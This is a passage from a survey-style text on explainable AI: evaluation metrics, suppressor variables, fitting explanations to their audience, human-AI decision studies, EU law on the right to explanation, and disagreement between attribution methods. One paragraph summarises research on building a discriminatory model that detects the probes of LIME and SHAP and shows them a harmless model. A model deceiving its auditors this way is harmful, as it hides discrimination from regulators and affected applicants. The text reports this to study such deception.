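Removing a feature also requires putting something in its place, and the choice can change the result. For the loan applicant, one can insert either the reference input's value or a zero:

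| Feature removed | Change in score with the reference input's value | Change in score with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | −30 |
| Debt | +15 | +30 |
| Late mark | +10 | +10 |

By the first column, an explanation should rank income above debt. By the second, the two are equally important.

Binder and colleagues replaced parts of each image with a blurred copy, which keeps the picture closer to a natural one. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than the same three methods when they randomised the model's weights. The two tests are both meant to measure whether a heatmap depends on the model, but they ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders.

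ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to solve the problem of unnatural inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it. The procedure is:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the explanation method under test.
2. Remove a certain share of the highest-ranked pixels from all the images.
3. Train a new model on the altered images, five times over to even out the effects of chance.
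4. Measure the new models' accuracy, and repeat with a larger share.

Because the new models were trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels contained useful information. The researchers also used artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. When a ranking put those features last, accuracy did not fall until they were removed.

Because this solution retrains the model, ROAR no longer tests the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result reflects the important features of the dataset more than those of the original model. In the earlier example of a lender whose data include both debt and monthly repayments, suppose the trained model relies entirely on debt. A faithful attribution ranks debt first. If someone removes debt and retrains, the new model can get the same information from repayments, and its accuracy stays the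 same. ROAR would then count against a correct explanation. The paper that introduced ROAR notes that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

This makes a flat curve hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. These methods may have ranked the wrong pixels highest, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information as the removed ones.

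ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps. The same researchers suspected that two rival methods had beaten theirs only because they produced smoother heatmaps. When the researchers smoothed their own heatmaps, the difference almost disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD. A developer could therefore raise a method's score by blurring its heatmaps, without learning anything more about the model.

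### Planting a known answer

A researcher who builds the task can know the correct explanation in advance. In Yona and Greenfeld's picture of an espresso and a baboon, for example, the label depends only on the espresso. Other researchers have added artificial lesions to brain scans or coloured certain parts of objects in synthetic images. An explanation scores well if it highlights the planted feature and nothing else.

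However, the model may not have learned the rule planted in the data. In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks with digits and simple shapes, the models were right on 99% of the test images, so they had almost certainly learned to use the correct object. The model for pairs of photographs was right on only about 77%. If a heatmap had highlighted the baboon in a picture that this model got wrong, it might have correctly shown that the model relied on the wrong object.

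Success on planted data may not carry over to real data either. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the best type of sparse autoencoder, TopK, recovered only 43% of the true features. In an easier version, where all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, so a researcher who had tried only that version would have thought TopK almost perfect. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered just three features in the easier version, although it still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data.

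Writing a model by hand, as with the lender's formula, avoids the question of what it has learned. Even then, planted rules are most useful for detecting when a method credits an irrelevant feature or misses a relevant one. They are less useful for checking exact shares, such as how much of the extra penalty belongs to debt.

### Comparing the metrics

By 2024, researchers had many such tests, but most studies used only one or two. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They applied 17 heatmap methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three types of model for each. They scored the results with 20 metrics, which gave 7,560 combinations. Eleven metrics measured faithfulness, six measured robustness (whether small changes to the input leave the explanation much the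 same) and three measured complexity.

Metrics for the same property often ranked methods differently. On images, Faithfulness Correlation ranked occlusion second of the 17 methods. Region Perturbation, which deletes patches of the image, ranked it third, but Pixel Flipping, which deletes pixels, ranked it sixteenth. A developer could have chosen a credible metric either to promote occlusion or to criticise it.

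Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in most cases about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and a version of DeepLIFT that uses Shapley values. For occlusion, gradient × input, ordinary DeepLIFT and one method related to GradCAM, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27% of cases. The rankings usually stayed similar across datasets and types of model, but they changed considerably between images, scans and point clouds.

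Klein and colleagues recommend using a large and varied set of metrics, ranking the methods separately on each one, and reporting both the average and the spread of each method's ranks. They suggest starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. It was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, but on images it ranked last on all three complexity metrics. Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME and KernelSHAP for inputs as large as images.

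Using more metrics protects against a flaw in one of them, but not against a flaw that most of them share. For example, the three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, yet they rated the compact patches produced by GradCAM and related methods as more complex than some heatmaps of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues think this is wrong. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they don't account for neighbouring pixels forming a single patch.

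The benchmark also only compares methods with one another, so the best of the 17 could still be unfaithful. Klein and colleagues did not include planted answers, which might have revealed this. They also left out language models, for which Chanin's later study of autoencoder metrics found a similar lack of reliable measures.

### An important feature with no information

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised 2026) that no metric can count as a test of correctness until someone has defined what a correct explanation is. They complain that developers usually start with an algorithm and then treat whatever it produces as the definition of importance. In their view, the usual axioms are useful checks but do not provide that definition.

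Their main evidence concerns features that help a model although they carry no information about the target. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. In a simple numerical version, disease is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, age is 1 for old patients and −1 for young ones, and blood pressure, measured from the average, is the sum of the two. All four kinds of patient are equally common.

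| Patient | Disease | Age | Blood pressure | Model: blood pressure − age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, sick | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Young, sick | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, healthy | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Young, healthy | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The model classifies every patient correctly. Age alone predicts illness no better than a coin toss, because half the patients in each age group are sick. Without age, the best model is right 75% of the time, because blood pressure cannot separate the two patients with a reading of 0. Statisticians call a feature like age a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

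For the young, sick patient, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both attribute 0 to blood pressure and 1 to age when the reference input is the average patient, with zeros for both features. A physician could easily conclude, wrongly, that youth is a sign of the disease.

A deletion test would not catch the problem. If someone replaces every patient's age with the average, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, so the test confirms that age is important. Retraining without age confirms it too, because accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general version for two features with random noise. Pixel flipping gives the uninformative feature an importance of

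α²c²s₁²

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁ is the amount of noise in the informative one, and α is a scaling factor. The result is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues found similar behaviour in most of the other methods they analysed, and Haufe and colleagues conclude that the methods and the metrics have the same blind spot.

Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property* as a first formal requirement. If a method gives feature xⱼ an importance that differs significantly from zero, xⱼ must be statistically associated with the target y. The Pattern method meets this requirement in their examples. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which here gives 1 to blood pressure and 0 to age. Newer versions extend the idea to non-linear models and meet the requirement under certain conditions.

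Haufe and colleagues say the property is only a necessary condition, but even that may be too strict. For example, a disease might occur when a patient has exactly one of two genes, each carried independently by half the population. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it completely. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both genes a score of zero. Yet Haufe and colleagues list discovering unknown interactions between genes among the things people want from explanations.

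Haufe and colleagues' wider proposal does not depend on this one property. They want developers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method for it, and check the method by proof and on data with a known answer. Developers should improve secondary qualities such as robustness only after these steps. Haufe and colleagues admit that no proof can show that the formal problem matches what users wanted, so the first step still depends on judgement.

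### True to the model or true to the data

On the opposing view, an explanation should describe the model, and the attribution for the young patient does so correctly. The model subtracts age, and it classifies her as sick because an average reading is high for someone so young. If her age were average too, the model's output would fall from 1 to 0. An explanation that assigned age zero importance would hide the model's use of one of its two inputs. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses.

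They reply that the word "uses" is unclear in such cases, because the model takes age into account only to cancel its effect. In the example, the output is 1 for every sick patient and −1 for every healthy one, regardless of age. The same question arises when a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight may mean that the model predicts performance from the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

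Each side is right about a different kind of change. If a healthy patient grows old, her blood pressure rises too, and the model's output stays at −1. If a clerk enters an old, healthy patient as young, the recorded blood pressure stays at 0 and the output rises to 1, a false diagnosis. The explanation should include age for a hospital that wants to know which data entries need checking, but leave it out for a researcher looking for signs of the disease.

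The same choice separates the two versions of the Shapley value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

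Even the conditional version does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues. For the young, sick patient, it gives half a point each to age and blood pressure. Neither her age nor her average blood pressure indicates the disease on its own, but the two together reveal it. "True to the data" can therefore mean at least two things, which supports Haufe and colleagues' demand for exact definitions. It does not support requiring association with the target in every explanation, because a faithful account of the model is also a well-defined goal.

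*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice, and expects this to differ between fields. It recommends that researchers test a method on realistic simulated data from their own field, with a known answer, before relying on it. A hospital, for example, could generate artificial patients whose blood pressure depends on age as it does in real patients, then check whether the method's explanations would lead a physician to mistake youth for a symptom.

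## Fitting the explanation to its reader and setting

A physician can misread an attribution that describes the model correctly, for example by taking youth for a sign of disease. A better test of faithfulness would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the reader's understanding of the explanation. The principle of embedment addresses the problem by requiring an explanation to fit its recipient's knowledge and the setting where it is used. It overlaps with NIST's principle that recipients should find an explanation meaningful.

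Ronge and colleagues divide embedment into two parts. One is *user interaction*, which can mean adapting to the person, as GUIDON did by tracking what each student knew. It can also mean letting people explore for themselves, as in a later system, NUCES, which gave users a network of linked facts in pictures, text and numbers.

*Context sensitivity* means adapting explanations to the field and to the knowledge behind the model. For example, researchers developed one method specifically for skin cancer classifiers, based on the factors that matter in that diagnosis. Explanations from Neches and Swartout's Explainable Expert System could draw on the knowledge used to develop it. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent would be a record of the training data and procedure, which can reveal gaps. For instance, if a lender's model can only evaluate people with valid salaries, it is hard to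 say how much salary matters to its decisions.

Ronge and colleagues think that model-agnostic methods cannot be sensitive to context. This is true of the calculation, but people can still adapt the result to its reader. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) distinguishes between methods that extract information from a black box and methods that organise this information for end users. A lender could calculate one set of Shapley values, then show an auditor the numbers and an applicant a sentence about them. However, presentation cannot add information that the calculation left out, so no rewording of the Shapley values would tell the applicant what income she needs.

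### What different readers need

Ronge and colleagues distinguish five target groups, adapting a scheme by Markus Langer and colleagues. Developers know a lot about machine learning, and deployers know their own field. People affected by a decision typically know neither. One person can belong to several groups.

| Reader | Purpose | What would help in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Improve the model | Cases that the model gets wrong, and the step that causes the error |
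| Deployer, such as the lender's management | Assess performance | The kinds of customer whose repayment the score predicts badly |
| User, such as a loan officer | Understand a particular result | The inputs behind this score, and any that may be out of date |
| Regulator | Judge whether the model is fair | How the formula treats late payers at every level of debt |
| Affected person | Judge whether the decision is fair | The facts that counted, and what would have changed the result |

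The refused applicant might therefore receive this letter:

> Your application scored 0, and we approve scores of 20 or more. We used your income of 30,000, your debt of 20,000 and a record of late payment. With everything else the same, either an income of 50,000 or a debt of 6,000 would have been enough. Please tell us if the record of late payment is wrong. Correcting it would not be enough by itself, but you would then need an income of only 40,000, or a debt of no more than 10,000.

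A regulator needs a different explanation:

> The score is income minus debt, in thousands. A record of late payment lowers the score by a further half of the debt, which is nothing for an applicant without debts, 5 points at a debt of 10,000 and 20 points at a debt of 40,000. An applicant with an income of 50,000, a debt of 30,000 and no such record scores 20 and gets the loan, while one with the same income and debt but a record of late payment scores 5 and does not get it.

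Both explanations describe the same formula accurately, but neither would suit the other reader. The applicant would have to work out her own options from the regulator's version, and the regulator could not tell from a single applicant's letter that the penalty for late payment grows with debt.

The setting also determines what a reader can do with an explanation. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) cites work by Sterz and colleagues, according to which a person overseeing an AI system needs enough knowledge of it, the power to intervene, self-control and suitable intentions to be effective. An explanation can supply only the knowledge. If a loan officer spots a wrong refusal but has no authority to reverse it, the lender's procedures need to change.

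### Decisions with an AI adviser

Experiments give little evidence that explanations generally improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. The experiments used older models, but combinations did worse most clearly where the AI alone was better than the person, which is now the case for many more tasks.

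Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Advice from the AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

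Accepting wrong advice in this way is called *overreliance*, and it can do serious harm in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays, which for the biased predictions highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

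| Help from the AI | Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 points |
| Normal predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have warned the clinicians about the bias, but they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a similar result. People who saw the model's weights corrected an obvious mistake less than people who did not see them.

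Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than finding the way out, but made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve quickly themselves.

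Few explanations of AI decisions let the reader check whether the decision is right. A loan officer who learns that debt contributed −12.5 to an applicant's score still can't tell whether the applicant would repay. A link to the bank record behind a late-payment mark would be more useful, because the officer could check whether the mark is correct.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants received the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Developers who adapt explanations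 to what users like may therefore make users' decisions worse. Embedment has to mean fitting the reader's task and knowledge, which can conflict with the reader's preferences.

### Finding faults in a model

Explanations look more useful when the reader's task is to find a fault, but the evidence is mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no control group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.

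Reliance on snow is also an easy fault to recognise. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked participants to act as quality testers for a company that sold a dog breed classifier. Some of the models were defective, for example because of wrong labels in the training data. Participants saw predictions with feature attributions and decided whether to recommend the model for sale. They mostly failed to use the attributions to identify defective models, and instead judged by whether the predictions were right.

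If a heatmap shows that a model recognises wolves by the snow around them, anyone can spot the fault, because everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. Wrong training labels may leave no mark on a heatmap that a tester would recognise, so finding them requires a method aimed at that fault, such as one that points to suspicious training cases. The experiment by Nofshin and colleagues supports the view that the method should suit the task, since the attributions that best helped people detect a forbidden feature were not the ones that best helped them predict a decision.

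### From a principle to a legal duty

European law makes part of embedment an obligation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and the dispute over what else the agency had to disclose reached the Court of Justice.

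An expert for the Vienna court had proposed a demanding list of disclosures, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. It ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

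The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual might not be enough. If the lender told the loan applicant only that an income of 50,000 would have been sufficient, she would not learn that it had also used her debt and payment record, which the letter above names along with her income.

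Companies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company must then give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. They rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

Two other EU laws contain similar rights. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, considers Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive the central provision for credit scoring. Member states have had to apply their national rules under the directive since 20 November 2026. The other law is the AI Act, whose right to explanation the European Commission reproduces in *Article 86*.

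| Law | When it applies | What a person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
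| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they significantly affect a person in a way that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR applies more broadly than the word "solely" suggests. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the judges held that the GDPR's rules cover an outside agency's score when the lender draws strongly on it. The directive's threshold is even lower, because the assessment need only *involve* automated processing.

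Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones other parts of the Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the delay covers the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements for them. For systems in Annex III, those rules start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 gives rights against "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply, it is uncertain whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

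The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that the article does not cover credit scoring, because the directive does. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the GDPR is also likely to limit the article's practical effect. The article should matter most when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI system, such as when choosing between job applicants, because the GDPR's rule may not cover these decisions.

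### Can current methods meet these duties?

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, derives requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. Each area requires different properties, and current explanation methods do not fully provide them. The largest gaps are in correctness and in estimates of how certain an explanation is.

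For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars the output of current explanation methods and asked for their reasoning. The scholars found problems with how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained, and whether people could use them to exercise their rights. The researchers could not say that any method in the study complied with the GDPR, though some scholars were still optimistic. The scholars' judgments of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help a person exercise their rights. The Court of Justice reasoned the same way a month later.

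Technical scores can miss this. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* translates the Act's duties into constraints on faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranks methods by their potential to comply. Developers can measure these, but a method could do well on all three and still give an applicant no grounds to dispute a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following Edwards and Veale, makes this objection to statutory rights in general. People need an explanation that helps them challenge a decision or get their data corrected, and even an accurate attribution may not do that.

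Górski goes further, arguing that technical explanations are unsuitable for consumers. Developers made these methods to improve their models, and lawyers in his earlier studies were unsure what to do with the passages a method had highlighted. The general weights a model gives to different factors can also mislead. Income may carry half the weight overall, even though credit history decided a particular person's case. Yet a Dutch appeal court required a company to disclose only such general weights. Górski calls this kind of formal compliance a "regulatory fiction".

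Górski wants lenders to give a *justification* instead, an argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual rules and that the consumer can answer. He compares this with a judge, who has to give legal reasons for a ruling but does not have to report which neurons fired. A judge who consults an expert also cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank likewise should not give a score as its only reason.

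The comparison is persuasive about what consumers need. A justification might explain, for example, why late payments are relevant to the risk of default, which no attribution does. However, Górski's distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it also creates a danger. A higher court can overturn a ruling on appeal if the judge's written reasons are bad. But if a lender writes a respectable justification for a score that came from something else, the applicant may refute all of it without addressing the real cause of her refusal.

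### When an explanation persuades without being true

This danger affects embedment as a whole, because adapting an explanation to an audience lets the author choose whatever the audience will accept. *Dun & Bradstreet* may be an example. According to the Vienna court, there were clear indications that the information CK received was false. The score the agency gave her indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not decide whether this was so, but it ruled that the agency would have to explain any such difference. The words "actually applied" therefore matter as much as the demand for plain language, because a clear account of a procedure the company did not use fails the legal test.

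A company can build a model to deceive explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the way both methods test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real cases. They trained a detector to recognise the altered inputs and send them to a harmless model, while they used a model that discriminated by race for the real cases. The explanations then pointed to the features the harmless model used. An applicant who received such an explanation, however plainly worded, would be worse off than with none, because she would have a reason to stop questioning the decision.

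The lender could also deceive applicants without saying anything false. It could truthfully tell everyone it refused what income would have been enough, and never mention the extra charge for late payers. Applicants would conclude that they earn too little, and nobody would question the charge. *The explanation dialogues* points out that companies and the people they assess may have different interests in what an explanation contains. Surveys of reader satisfaction would not reveal the problem, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that omits what they would have objected to.

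Explanations can still differ between readers. The letter to the applicant and the account for the regulator differ greatly, but anyone with the formula can confirm both. Embedment is safe as long as the audience determines only which true statements an explanation includes and how it expresses them. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* supports putting truth before fit to the audience, because it treats trust and accountability as goals that depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness. A developer should therefore check an explanation against the model before asking whether readers understand it.

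Applicants can rarely make that check themselves, so someone with access to the model has to do it. A regulator can test the letter's main claim by running the lender's model once with an income of 50,000. Detecting a selective explanation takes more work, because the regulator would have to compare many letters with the model's decisions and look for inputs, such as the late mark, that often affect the outcome but never appear in the letters.

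## Using the principles to compare and criticise methods

A regulator who can check a lender's letters against its model must still decide what kind of explanation to demand. The table below uses the five principles to compare six methods. Ronge and colleagues discuss LIME, counterfactuals, extracted decision trees and relevance propagation using these principles. The row on attribution graphs extends their scheme to a method they do not cover, and most entries under scientific testing come from other researchers' experiments.

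| Method | Computing edges | Dimensionality reduction | Traceability or blaming | Embedment | Scientific testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Indirectly, when altered inputs cross the boundary | One decision, a few features | Blames features through their weights | Ignores the field of use, though people can adapt the result | Its developers tested it on models and people |
| Shapley attributions | Weakly: the comparison is with a reference input, not the boundary | One decision, but a share for every feature | Blames features, under exact axioms | Lay readers need help with the numbers | Close to guessing at predicting the effect of small changes |
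| Counterfactuals | Directly: they move the case across the boundary | One decision, usually few changes | Blame the features they change | Useful as advice if the person can make the changes | One run of the model checks them, but retraining can invalidate them |
| Extracted decision trees | Display the tree's boundary, which approximates the model's | A smaller model replaces the original | Trace the tree, not the original | Readable if short and built on familiar features | People could read them, which does not show they understood the original |
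| Relevance propagation | Misses it: it divides up a score | One decision, but a value for every pixel | Traces the network, then displays only blame | Suits readers who can judge the highlighted regions | Good or poor depending on the test |
| Attribution graphs | Miss it: they show how an output arose | Drop most links, but can keep hundreds of nodes | Trace the model's steps, with gaps in the attention layers | Suit specialists | Interventions on the model confirm some steps and contradict others |

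Every method in the table simplifies something and traces or assigns blame, so the other columns are more useful for telling the methods apart. Only counterfactuals and extracted trees work directly with a decision boundary, so they suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. Relevance propagation and attribution graphs both follow the original model's internal steps, but only the graphs display them.

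### Four papers under criticism

Ronge and colleagues applied their taxonomy to four papers and objected mostly to vague goals and a lack of tests with users. They judge Ribeiro and colleagues' paper most favourably because it reports several user studies of LIME, though it never makes clear who the explanations are for. The objection that LIME's main goal, trust, was tested only with simulated users is too strong, because students in the husky experiment were asked before and after seeing the explanations whether they trusted the classifier.

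In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, which violate the conservation rule that earlier versions relied on. They want people to be able to verify that a model makes fair decisions and does not discriminate. The method would be useful to regulators if it allowed this, but the paper does not test whether anyone can detect discrimination with it.

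*Generating Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks and colleagues, introduces the method that generates sentences about images. The method is meant to serve non-experts and also to help people understand the classifier's mistakes, which is a developer's concern. The paper tests neither purpose with users.

Bastani and colleagues are clearer about their audience in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They want data scientists who know machine learning to be able to validate a complex model by reading a decision tree extracted from it, but they tested only whether people could read the trees.

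All these complaints concern embedment or scientific testing. Each of the four methods follows at least one of the first three principles, and Ronge and colleagues do not criticise any method for not following the others.

### Can the principles rank methods?

Ronge and colleagues argue that every method in the taxonomy must follow at least one of the first three principles. If so, following one of them does not show that a method is good. For example, a program could highlight three random words in a text and present them as the reason for the model's output. It would satisfy two of the principles, because it attributes the output to input features and its result is much simpler than the model, even though that result has nothing to do with the model.

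A defender of the scheme can reply that methods comply with the principles in different ways and to different degrees. For example, an extracted tree displays a decision boundary, while LIME only uses one. An attribution graph that leaves out the attention layers traces less of the model than one that includes them.

This reply works for comparisons within one principle if compliance with it can be measured. It helps less when the principles conflict. A shorter attribution graph is simpler but may merge steps the model performs separately, and the scheme has no rule for weighing simplicity against traceability. One explanation is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every principle and better on one. For example, the counterfactual "an income of 50" is better than "an income of 50, a debt of 10 and no late mark" because both lead to approval, but the longer one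 includes changes the applicant does not need. LIME and attribution graphs cannot be ranked this way, because LIME gives a shorter explanation but the graphs give a better trace.

The reader's purpose can settle many of these cases. The refused applicant should start from the column on computing edges, and a regulator investigating how the lender charges late payers should start from traceability. Ronge and colleagues offer the principles as a tool for analysis, which suits this use better than an overall ranking of methods would.

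Embedment and scientific testing separate good methods from bad ones more clearly, because a method can fail them outright. The program that highlights random words would fail an experiment in which researchers removed those words and recorded the model's output.

### How often methods disagree

A user who cannot rank methods may try several and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who worked with feature attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers were not comparable, so different numbers alone did not bother them. They objected when two methods named different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist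 had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k

Features rank by the size of their numbers, ignoring the sign. The loan applicant's Shapley shares and plain gradient disagree on almost every measure:

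| | Shapley share | Rank | Plain gradient | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Debt | −12.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Late mark | −7.5 | 3 | −10 | 1 |

For the top two features, the feature agreement is ½, because only debt is on both lists. The rank correlation over all three features is −1, the lowest possible value, because the orders are opposite. Income also has opposite signs in the two explanations. Both explanations are still correct, because the Shapley shares divide the gap in the model's output between the applicant and the reference input, while the gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each feature.

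Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. On a dataset describing criminal defendants by seven features, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with those in the second.

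Disagreement was generally greater on a credit dataset with 20 features, and greater still on sentences from news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

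Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% lacked a principled approach, which is the first two groups combined, or 12 of 14 people.

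### Why no method is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason for the disagreements. They show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model g to the original model f on altered versions of an input x₀. Each explanation is the g that solves

min over g in G: E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where G is the set of linear models, ξ is a random alteration, ℓ measures the error of g, and E is the average over the alterations. The methods differ in how they measure the error and how they alter the input:

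| Alteration | Methods |
|---|---|
| Add random noise to each feature | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME (a version of LIME) |
| Scale the whole input towards zero | Integrated Gradients, gradient × input |
| Switch features on and off | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |

This fits the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found, since each closely agreeing pair alters the input in the same way.

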